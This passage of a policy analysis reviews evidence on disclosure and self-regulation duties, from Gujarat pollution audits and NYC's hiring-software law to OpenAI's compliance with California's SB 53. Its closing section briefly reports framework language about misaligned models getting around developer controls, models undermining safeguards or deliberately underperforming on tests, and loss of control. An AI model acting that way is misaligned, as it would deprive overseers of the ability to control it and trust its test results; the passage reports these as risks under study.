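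When Ho and colleagues corrected the faulty assumption but kept the rest of California as the comparison, a smaller decline in Los Angeles remained. That decline disappeared when they compared the county with its southern neighbors or added campylobacter, another common cause of food poisoning, to the illnesses they counted.

Jin and Leslie (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading: Reply*, stood by their original conclusion. They found a pronounced decline relative to central and northern California, but accepted that the decline was not statistically significant relative to the rest of Southern California. Grading could still have worked if it also improved restaurants across the county line, for example through chains with kitchens on both sides, but Ho and colleagues found no significant spillovers of this kind. The outbreak is the simpler explanation,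 though neither side can rule out a small effect of grading.

Ho and colleagues didn't reexamine the findings on hygiene scores and customer demand. But scores can rise without kitchens getting cleaner if inspectors grade more generously when a grade affects a restaurant's income. The Transparency Policy Project notes that Ho's earlier research found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies among inspectors in New York.

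There is firmer evidence that customers respond to bad grades when they notice them. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes how researchers worked with San Francisco and the review website Yelp to put hygiene scores on restaurants' pages. Purchase intentions fell by 12 percent at low-scoring restaurants relative to others, and a prominent warning on the worst ones produced a further 9 percent fall. Restaurants with a warning were also less likely to receive a second one, but warnings depend on the city inspectors' scores, so this still does not show whether illness fell.

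### Plans that companies write for themselves

The pollution-prevention plans that some American states began to require from factories around 1990 are a closer precedent for safety frameworks. Like the state AI laws, these requirements were management-based regulation. Each factory had to review its own production processes, then set goals and procedures for reducing the risk of pollution.

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared factories in the 14 states that adopted management-based regulations for toxic chemicals with factories elsewhere. She used several years of data on about 31,000 factories from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database in which factories report how much of each listed chemical they release.

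Bennear found that plants subject to the planning laws cut their toxic releases by roughly 30 percent more than other plants did. They were also more likely to change their processes to create less waste. The difference lasted about six years after a state adopted its law and then faded. One possible reason is that plants find cheap improvements in their first review, such as fixing a leaking valve or eliminating an unnecessary solvent, and find less worth doing in later ones.

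This is strong evidence that self-written plans are not always empty. Some of these laws were weaker than SB 53 in one respect. Massachusetts, for example, required factories to prepare a plan but let them decide whether to carry it out. A manager who has to list every use of a toxic chemical may find one that wastes money and end it without a regulator forcing her to.

Factories pay for the chemicals they waste, so looking for waste can save them money. The result is therefore less likely to extend to plans whose main recommendations would only cost the company money.

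The data also have a weakness, because factories estimate their own releases and don't have to report chemicals they use below a certain quantity. A factory just above this threshold could cut its chemical use slightly, stop reporting, and seem to have eliminated its pollution. In *What Do We Really Know?* (2008), Bennear estimated that the threshold might explain up to 40 percent of the apparent decline in toxic releases in Massachusetts. States that adopted planning laws may also have enforced other environmental laws more strictly. At petroleum refineries, much of the fall in toxic releases after public reporting began seems to have been a byproduct of conventional limits on other pollutants.

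*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* reports separate evidence that planning programs can reduce pollution. It uses differences in when states adopted their programs and what the programs contained, along with the federal Pollution Prevention Act of 1990, and finds a significant effect on toxic releases at individual plants. Both analyses rely largely on the same self-reported inventory, so their agreement doesn't remove doubts about the data.

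### When companies kept a promise to police themselves

Averages don't show which companies follow through. The law professor Jodi Short and the management scholar Michael Toffel studied an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) program that lowers penalties for companies that look for their own violations, report them and correct them. A company that joins in effect promises to police itself.

Short and Toffel's early results appear in Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008). Facilities that joined went on to have fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators scrutinized them less. Both effects were strong among facilities with clean compliance records, but Short and Toffel found no evidence of either among facilities with poor records.

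These regulators apparently did better than the judges who deferred to untested grievance procedures. They eased up on only some of the companies that made the promise, generally those whose performance had improved. They had an advantage over judges because they could look up years of inspection results for the same facility.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined when promises to self-regulate led to better compliance, using facilities subject to the federal Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep their promises when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. Those that had promised under an explicit threat of sanctions were less likely to follow through than those that had volunteered, perhaps because making the promise was enough to remove the threat.

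Close inspection helped, but a direct threat when facilities made their commitments seemed to attract less sincere promises. This complicates the usual advice to regulators to raise penalties. Facilities with poor records were again the least likely to follow through, and Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can't replace conventional enforcement. They couldn't assign promises at random, so some of the facilities that volunteered were probably planning to improve anyway.

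### Inspectors who chose workplaces by lottery

Inspectors usually visit workplaces where something has gone wrong. Injuries tend to fall after an unusually bad year whether or not an inspector visits, so a before-and-after comparison can make a useless inspection look effective. California's workplace safety agency avoided this problem by randomly selecting some of the workplaces it inspected in hazardous industries.

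*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces picked at random for inspection with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) said that the inspected workplaces had 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower costs for workers' compensation, the insurance that covers injured employees' medical care and lost wages.

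The researchers found no harm to employment, wages, sales, credit ratings or the firms' chances of survival. With about 800 workplaces, they could have missed a small harm but would probably have detected a large one. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that employers respond to regulators mainly by producing paperwork. Safety inspectors walk through the building, so an employer can't satisfy them with a manual if a machine has no guard.

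Johnson, Levine and Toffel later studied a federal program that sends inspectors to workplaces with injury rates two to four times the national average. Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy that funded the study, describes it as a large, multi-site randomized trial. The team again found about 9 percent fewer serious injuries, over the five years after an inspection. Because the state and federal results agree, the California result is less likely to be due to chance.

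### How pollution audits in Gujarat became symbolic

Governments often rely on private auditors because they can't afford enough inspectors. The best evidence on whether such audits work comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the High Court introduced them in 1996 after deciding that ordinary inspections had failed to enforce pollution limits. Factories likely to pollute heavily had to hire a certified auditor every year. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the state's pollution regulator.

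The audit rules looked strict. Every audit team needed four members with relevant degrees, and the regulator had to recertify the team every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification, and a factory that filed no report could be closed and have its water and electricity cut off.

But the factory chose the auditor and paid the bill. An auditor known to be lenient would attract more clients, and if the two sides agreed on the result in advance, neither had any reason to pay for laboratory tests. Factories reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (then about $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the area, cost around 40,000 rupees, so many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

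The regulator believed the reports were too inaccurate to use as evidence, so its staff gave them only a cursory review. Industry representatives then asked the High Court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator never followed them up, but the court refused. By then, factories were buying reports that they, the auditors and the regulator all regarded as unreliable, because the law still required them. This differs from what Meyer and Rowan expected, which was that organizations would protect empty procedures by assuming good faith.

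### Changing who chose and paid the auditors

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A lottery put 233 of them under new audit rules for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 continued to hire their own auditors. The new rules changed four things:

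1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, so the factory couldn't shop for a lenient one or dismiss one who reported a violation.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of real measurements and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced and repeated a random fifth of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
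4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Each change made up for a weakness in the others. A higher fee alone would do little if a factory could still secretly pay the auditor for a good report. Repeat measurements alone would leave auditors dependent on clients who wanted leniency. Random assignment would help little if the fee were too low to pay for the laboratory.

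Toward the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at factories under the old rules without warning the auditors, which let Duflo and colleagues compare the auditors' reports with actual chimney emissions. The auditors had reported 93 percent of these factories as within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found 59 percent above it.

The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit. They put 73 percent of these factories at between 75 and 100 percent of the permitted level, while the colleges found only 19 percent in that range. Some factories were much cleaner than their auditors had reported. An auditor could avoid both trouble and expense by skipping the measurements and writing down a number slightly below the limit for every factory.

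Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29 percent of readings as compliant. The new rules reduced false reports by about 80 percent, but some remained. Auditors still placed 39 percent of the factories under the new rules just below the particle limit, compared with 14 percent in the repeat measurements.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and these firms reported more pollution at the factories that hadn't chosen or paid them. A change of personnel therefore doesn't explain the improvement. Gratitude for higher pay doesn't explain it either, because taking real measurements raised an auditor's costs by an estimated 26,000 rupees, while the average fee rose by only 21,000.

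Factories responded to the more truthful reports by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed both groups and found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average under the new rules. One common measure of organic waste in water had a standard deviation of 203 milligrams per liter at factories whose wastewater received no further treatment, so a fall of 0.21 standard deviations in that measure would be about 43 milligrams per liter. The legal limit was 30 milligrams per liter.

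Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, so a regulator who counted only compliant readings would have missed the benefit. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit, so the heaviest polluters had the most to fear. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories in the sample that filed audits. Truthful reports might have had no effect if the regulator had been unwilling to impose such penalties.

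The average also depends partly on a few old-rule factories with extremely high readings. Capping the most extreme values lowered the estimated reduction to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The researchers argued against capping because those factories had long records of violations and other samples from the same sites were also very dirty.

The four changes came as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Auditors' readings at the factories under the new rules jumped when pay for accuracy began in the second year, which is some separate evidence that it had an effect, but something else could have changed at the same time. Duflo and colleagues also warn that their results may not apply to other industries or countries. A careless or dishonest auditor is fairly easy to catch in this setting, because two people with the same instruments can measure the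 same chimney ten days apart and expect similar readings.

The strict 1996 rules on auditors' qualifications, rotation and punishment failed to produce honest reports for more than a decade. Changing who selected, paid and checked the auditors made the reports much more honest within two years. Under Illinois's AI law, the developer will still choose and pay its auditor.

### Features of the duties that changed conduct

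The successful duties had several features in common, though these studies can't show which ones were necessary. Regulators that measured outcomes carefully often had the power to punish as well. The Gujarat experiment comes closest to isolating one feature, because it changed the auditors' independence while the pollution limits and penalties stayed the same.

Every case has measurable outcomes, partly because researchers couldn't have estimated an effect without them. Measurable outcomes don't guarantee success, as the hospital report cards show. The planning laws seem to have had some effect even without independent checks or strong sanctions, perhaps because reducing waste also saved the factories money.

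| Duty | Measurable outcome | Audience able to act | Independent check | Credible sanction | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailed water reports (Bennear and Olmstead) | Violations of water standards | Customers and local officials | State oversight of testing | Existing water law | 30–44% fewer violations |
| Mine records in financial reports (Christensen and colleagues) | Citations and injuries | Investors | Federal inspectors | Fines and lower share prices | 11% fewer citations, 13% fewer injuries |
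| Pollution-prevention plans (Bennear) | Toxic releases | Plant managers, regulators and neighbors | Weak, since factories reported their own releases | Weak for failing to carry out a plan | About 30% larger cut in releases, fading after six years |
| Promises of self-policing (Short and Toffel) | Abnormal toxic releases and compliance | Regulators | Inspections | Penalties under existing law | Improvement, but not at facilities with poor records |
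| Random workplace inspections (Levine and colleagues) | Injuries and compensation costs | Inspectors | The inspection itself | Fines and orders to fix hazards | 9% fewer injuries |
| Gujarat audits, old rules (Duflo and colleagues) | Pollution readings | Regulator, which disregarded the reports | None in practice | Severe on paper | 29% of readings falsely compliant |
| Gujarat audits, new rules (Duflo and colleagues) | Pollution readings | Regulator | Assigned auditors and repeat measurements | Fines, closure and loss of utilities | About 80% fewer false reports, less pollution |
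| Hospital report cards (Dranove and colleagues) | Deaths after surgery | Patients and referring doctors | State adjustment for risk | Loss of patients and reputation | Surgeons avoided severely ill patients |

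## Outside checks on earlier AI disclosure duties

Researchers could estimate the effects of the mine and factory rules because somebody was already recording injuries and toxic releases. AI disclosure duties rarely come with a comparable record. Outsiders have mostly checked compliance by searching for the required documents and reading any they found. They have done this for a New York City law on hiring software, a set of promises to the White House, and a California law on training data.

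### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers that rely heavily on certain software to choose whom to hire or promote. These employers must have an independent auditor test the software for racial and gender bias each year, post the results on their websites, and notify applicants that they use the software. The city enacted the law in 2021, and it took effect in July 2023.

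The main figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If the software advances 50 percent of men and 35 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in federal discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 warrants a closer look. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can comply by publishing a low ratio and continuing to use the software.

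For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues recruited 155 Cornell University students to look for these documents in the fall of 2023. The students acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and job listings. Across 391 employers, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had posted both. Among the 267 employers that were hiring in New York at the time, they counted 14 audit reports and 12 notices.

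The sample is mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses. The researchers also drew it from a list that included employers they already knew had posted audits, which probably raised the count. But the students didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants.

### Why silence is hard to interpret

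About 95 percent of the employers had posted no audit, but that doesn't mean they broke the law. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it override other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could buy the same program but give its scores different weight, and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision.

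Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and can't tell whether the law required one. The term describes what the public knows, and the employer may be either obeying the law or breaking it. The employer may not use such software, may have concluded that the law doesn't cover it, may still be looking for an auditor, or may be hiding a bad result. Researchers can count the employers that comply, but they don't know how many are required to.

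The researchers also had emails sent to employers asking about anything the students had missed. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, and two sent audits that the students hadn't found. Even a posted audit can be ambiguous. One employer published its audit with a long disclaimer arguing that the law didn't cover its software.

Frontier developers have less room to argue that they aren't covered, because the state laws define them by computing power and revenue. But if a developer files no incident report, California's Office of Emergency Services can't tell whether nothing happened or the developer decided that an event fell outside the law's narrow definition of an incident.

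### The audits that employers chose to publish

The published audits looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. The software may have been fair, but Wright and colleagues report that auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) said many hiring tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below 0.8. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

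Withholding a bad audit can make financial sense. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and the plaintiff could use the published ratio as evidence. One employer took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups before the students began their search, and didn't reply when the researchers contacted it. If other employers did the same, the public record would make hiring software look fairer than it is, even if every published figure were accurate.

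The audits also omitted a fifth of the ratios because the group involved made up less than 2 percent of the data, which the city's rules allow. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules largely let auditors decide how to examine the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found only 44 public audit reports by November 2024. They note that critics, including some of the auditors who had carried out these audits, argued that the audits weren't full evaluations of the hiring tools.

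### The state's audit of enforcement

A regulator could resolve much of this uncertainty by asking employers how they use their software. But enforcement of Local Law 144 depended on complaints, and applicants who don't know that software rejected them have no reason to complain. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published their study.

New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli examined New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. His December 2025 audit called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the state auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances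 of potential noncompliance that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had missed, while the department had found one.

The department had particular trouble when employers disclosed no AI use and posted no audit, according to a newsletter from the Comptroller that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. The students couldn't interpret these same cases. The state auditors' results suggest that a more careful review can find some of the missing violations, although the auditors called them only potential violations.

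The city promised improvements, but there seems to be no published follow-up on whether it made them. City & State (2026) reported in August on another state audit, which criticized the city for relying on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use. A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual list contained a record number of tools. A longer list may reflect better reporting or more use of AI, and it doesn't show how many tools the agencies left out.

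### Promises to the White House

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test their models for dangers, protect model weights and report publicly on what their models can and can't do. Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had made public by the end of 2024.

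The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on about 76 percent of the points, and the whole team settled the rest. Many disagreements arose because the commitments were vague. For example, companies had promised to work on "advancing privacy" without saying what would count.

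The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for leading developers, averaged 74 percent, while the other companies averaged 41 percent. Part of this gap may exist because a few signatories do little model development, so the commitments fit their businesses poorly.

Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The results section gives an average of 22.9 percent, but only the lower figure fits the individual scores.) Only Anthropic described a program for detecting insider threats.

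A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company left its weights unprotected. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and a company may keep quiet about its security to avoid helping thieves. Its actual practice could therefore be much better than its score.

The rubric could also make companies look better than they were. Fourteen received full credit for marking AI-generated audio and images, many because they made no models that produced either. Meta earned the child-protection point by working with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even when the company's other conduct contradicted it.

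Burnat and Davidson cite these scores as consistent with their theory that AI vendors meet visible requirements while doing too little to reduce harm. But the scores can't be used to test that theory, because they cover only what companies made public. They also don't show that the commitments changed what companies did, since a company could earn points for work it would have done anyway.

### What developers posted about their training data

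California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems to post documentation about their training data. The duty began on January 1, 2026, and covers systems released since 2022, according to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*. The documentation must include a "high-level summary" that addresses twelve topics, such as the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal information. The law has no penalty clause. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* explains that the Attorney General can enforce it through the state's Unfair Competition Law.

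Lawmakers weakened the bill before passing it. According to Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, an earlier version required "a description" of the datasets. After objections about feasibility and trade secrets, lawmakers changed this to "a high-level summary" and let developers give the number of data points in general ranges. The result resembles the compromise over Norway's Housemaid Law that Aubert described.

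Shen and colleagues also read the first postings from three major developers. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is a short general statement about all its systems. In it, OpenAI says it uses public data, data from partners, information from users and trainers, and synthetic data. Google's statement is similarly brief, though the company acknowledges that its datasets may include copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic wrote the most detailed statement and tried to address every topic.

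Shen and colleagues compared what the law requires with what people would need to know. They concluded that none of the three was specific enough to protect personal data or copyright, or to help anyone change how developers use data. For example, someone who wants to know whether a company trained a model on her blog needs a way to check for her own pages, which a general summary doesn't provide. Model Republic's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* was harsher about Anthropic's posting, which its author thought mostly repeated what people already knew about the industry.

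A developer can address a required topic and still reveal very little. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) has a section headed "Sources and Owners of Datasets", which says that the company uses "publicly accessible, licensed, and proprietary datasets" but names no outside source.

The wording of the law seems to make some difference to what companies disclose. The EU's AI Act also requires a summary of training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers one named model and has sections on the types and quantities of its data, whereas OpenAI gave California a single statement for all its systems.

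### xAI's challenge to the law

xAI, the Elon Musk company that makes the Grok chatbot, sued in December 2025 to block AB 2013, which it called a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It argues that the law takes its property without compensation and forces it to speak, among other constitutional claims.

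In March 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He accepted that training datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had described the industry in general terms without showing what was distinctive about its own data. He also thought the law probably regulated only commercial speech, which receives less constitutional protection. He reasoned that the disclosures would help the public choose between AI models (The Volokh Conspiracy, *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, 2026).

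xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18, 2026. The judges appeared skeptical of xAI's position, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They had published no decision by November 28, Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports, so the law remained in force.

The other developers' vague postings may help California win. The research group LawAI argues that if the Attorney General treats OpenAI's and Anthropic's statements as sufficient, xAI will find it harder to claim that compliance means giving away secrets. But such general statements also weaken Bernal's reason for upholding the law, because customers can hardly use them to choose between two models when both developers say they used public, licensed and synthetic data.

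The law firm Goodwin (2026) expects other developers to base their postings on OpenAI's and Anthropic's. If the state accepts these postings, the two companies will have largely defined what a "high-level summary" is, as the theory of legal endogeneity predicts. The state has not commented so far, but that doesn't mean it has accepted them.

A Ninth Circuit ruling on climate disclosure from earlier in November may matter more for safety frameworks than for training data. The court voted two to one to let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy. But it found that a duty to report climate-related financial risks was probably unconstitutional because it called for predictive and subjective judgments, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws*. AB 2013 mostly requires facts about existing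 data, whereas the frontier laws require developers to assess catastrophes that haven't happened. The ruling is still open to further review, and a court might view public safety differently from investors' interests.

### What these checks can detect

A disclosure duty can fail because a company publishes nothing, publishes a document with no useful information, or publishes an informative document but doesn't change its practices. Outside checks detect the first two failures much better than the third.

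| Check | No document | Empty document | Informative document, no effect on practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for hiring audits (Wright and colleagues) | Yes, but not whether the law required one | Yes, for the few audits posted | No |
| Scoring of White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Yes, but the company may have acted without publishing | Partly, since vague statements could fail an indicator | No |
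| Reading of training-data postings (Shen and colleagues) | Yes, for the developers examined | Yes | No |

The Comptroller's audit doesn't fit easily into the table because it examined the city's enforcement. It could identify missing documents that the city had overlooked, but it didn't test whether bias audits made hiring fairer. To test that, researchers would need impact ratios from before and after the law, including from employers that didn't publish them.

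None of these checks can reliably detect that a detailed document is false. Shen and colleagues explain that it is extremely hard to work out from a finished model what data went into it. In Gujarat, researchers caught false pollution reports by measuring the same chimneys again, but outsiders have no similar way to check a developer's account of its training data.

The best evidence in any of this research that practice changed is one employer's reply to Wright and colleagues. The employer said it used hiring software elsewhere but chose not to use it for jobs in New York City, to comply with Local Law 144. If that is true, the law changed what the company did, although applicants benefited only if the people who reviewed them instead were less biased than the software. A student searching the company's website would have found no audit, just as they would have found none on the website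 of an employer that ignored the law.

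## What frontier developers published and what they did in 2026

Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so a developer that departs from its framework can be violating California law. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has twice accused OpenAI of such violations. California's attorney general also sued OpenAI in November, though the suit relies on older laws.

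Most of the public evidence therefore concerns OpenAI, which has published some fairly specific rules. Critics can catch a company breaking a specific rule more easily than a vague one, so this doesn't mean OpenAI is worse at keeping its promises than its competitors are.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the misalignment safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February. It was the first release that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity, the level at which a model could remove bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyberattacks. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it did this as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this level.

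OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the rules for a High model. The company uses this policy to decide what safeguards a dangerous model needs. For each kind of capability, a table lists the threshold, the potential harm and the required safeguards. At the High level in cybersecurity, these include protections against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions.

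The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by deploying GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards its framework required. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI denied this. The company said a model needs these safeguards only if it combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out many steps without human direction. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card. Its tests and its Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, had found that the model lacked such autonomy.

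The disputed rule requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". It doesn't mention autonomy. The phrase OpenAI relied on, "in conjunction with", appears in the neighboring column, which describes possible harms. OpenAI warns there that a model with both cyber skills and long-range autonomy could get around the company's controls and undermine its ability to manage every other risk.

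OpenAI's reading therefore depends on matching the safeguard in one column to that particular harm in the other. The framework gives this reading some support, because the column heading describes the safeguards as "risk-specific" and the company's procedure is to identify the ways a deployment could cause severe harm and then choose safeguards for each. If a model can't act alone for long, the harm that the misalignment safeguards address may not arise.

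But another part of the framework supports the Midas Project's position. It lists several claims that OpenAI could make in a safeguards report to show that a misaligned model wouldn't cause severe harm, including that the model lacks the autonomy to do so. This suggests that OpenAI should argue a lack of autonomy in the report rather than treat it as a reason to skip the safeguards. It also narrows the dispute, because OpenAI might have satisfied the rule by formally documenting the evidence it says it had.

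This line on misalignment concerns large-scale "internal deployment", meaning use inside the company. OpenAI separately requires safeguards against misuse before it gives a High cyber model to customers. Releasing GPT-5.3-Codex to customers therefore wouldn't by itself have broken the misalignment line. To prove a breach, the attorney general would probably need to know how widely OpenAI's own staff used the model and what safeguards were in place.

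OpenAI and The Midas Project also disagreed on the facts about the model's autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI trusted the autonomy tests it had, although it had assumed the worst when it was uncertain about the model's cyber skills. It may have had better evidence on autonomy, but the difference weakens its claim to have been cautious.

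Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought that the wording was clear and that OpenAI should have followed the rule or changed it before the release. If a rule really is unclear, a company that calls its new interpretation a clarification doesn't have to publish and justify a change under SB 53.

The Midas Project has the stronger case based on the wording alone, but no one has yet proven that OpenAI broke the law. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

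### A second framework for the law

On May 28, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for regulators. It is OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of a fuller framework that the company keeps under the EU's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks and that the new document applied relevant parts of that framework to specific legal obligations.

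The two documents differ in scope and in what they commit OpenAI to do.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own policy for severe risks | Compliance with California and EU rules |
| Size of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
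| Main risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Capability levels | High and Critical | Three tiers, except for harmful manipulation |
| Response to the highest level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No specific response; OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable |

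The legal document is broader in some respects. It covers much smaller disasters and adds harmful manipulation, a risk close to the "persuasion" category that OpenAI removed from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. It also has no equivalent of the older policy's clause letting OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model with weaker ones.

But the legal document contains fewer rules that could constrain OpenAI. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development if a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity, until it has specified suitable safeguards and security controls. Tier 3 in the legal document describes almost the same capability but doesn't require a halt. OpenAI promises "appropriate" mitigations that take account of the model's capability, and it decides what is appropriate.

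OpenAI's official SB 53 framework also has no counterpart to the rule disputed in February. If OpenAI released another model with High cyber capability, a critic couldn't cite a line in the framework that specifically requires misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. This doesn't show that OpenAI wrote the framework to avoid another dispute, since a document that covers two legal regimes may naturally be more general. But the part of OpenAI's safety policy that California most clearly enforces is less specific than the part that OpenAI calls its foundation.

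### The missing risk tiers

In September, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three more times. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, in September. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI hadn't published a risk tier for any of them. The complaint focused on the missing assessment for loss of control. A fine for three violations couldn't exceed $3 million.

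Forlini describes the legal framework as requiring OpenAI to assign every new model a tier from one to three in each of its four risk categories, with different mitigations for each tier. The framework itself contains weaker promises. It gives no tiers for harmful manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release. The tiers in the other three categories have descriptions and examples of a model's abilities, but no mitigations. OpenAI says that it uses tiers to estimate risks "where appropriate and practicable". It promises to publish "details" of its assessments when it launches a model, but does not expressly promise to publish the tier.

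This wording does not commit OpenAI to publishing four scores, so the simplest complaint, that it promised them and left them out, fails. A stronger complaint relies on the duties surrounding the tiers. OpenAI says it reviews the tiers for each risk category when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. It also says it records its assessment results in a model report, which it equates with SB 53's transparency report. SB 53 requires large developers to summarize such assessments in that report.

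If OpenAI assessed the chance of losing control of Astra, customers and the public should be able to find a summary of its conclusions. If it didn't, it seems to have skipped a step in its own framework. A summary needn't use the word "tier", so OpenAI could have provided one by reporting the substance elsewhere.

Forlini reports that OpenAI published evaluations of GPT-5.6 and Astra under the Preparedness Framework and rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity. The definition of Critical is nearly identical to that of Tier 3, so an informed reader can work out Astra's cyber tier. The biological and chemical levels also match closely in the two documents. For these risks, OpenAI seems to have tested the model but not translated the results into tiers.

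Loss of control has no similar translation. The Preparedness Framework tracks AI self-improvement, which is related but concerns how much a model could speed up AI research. It also describes research on models that undermine safeguards or deliberately do badly in tests. Neither produces a rating of how well OpenAI could direct or shut down a model. The Midas Project says the evaluations under the framework included no loss-of-control assessment.

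OpenAI told Forlini that it was confident it complied. It pointed to the system cards and repeated that the Preparedness Framework was the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explained how those practices met legal requirements. This reply works fairly well for cyber risk, where the two documents match, but it doesn't explain why there is no published tier for loss of control.

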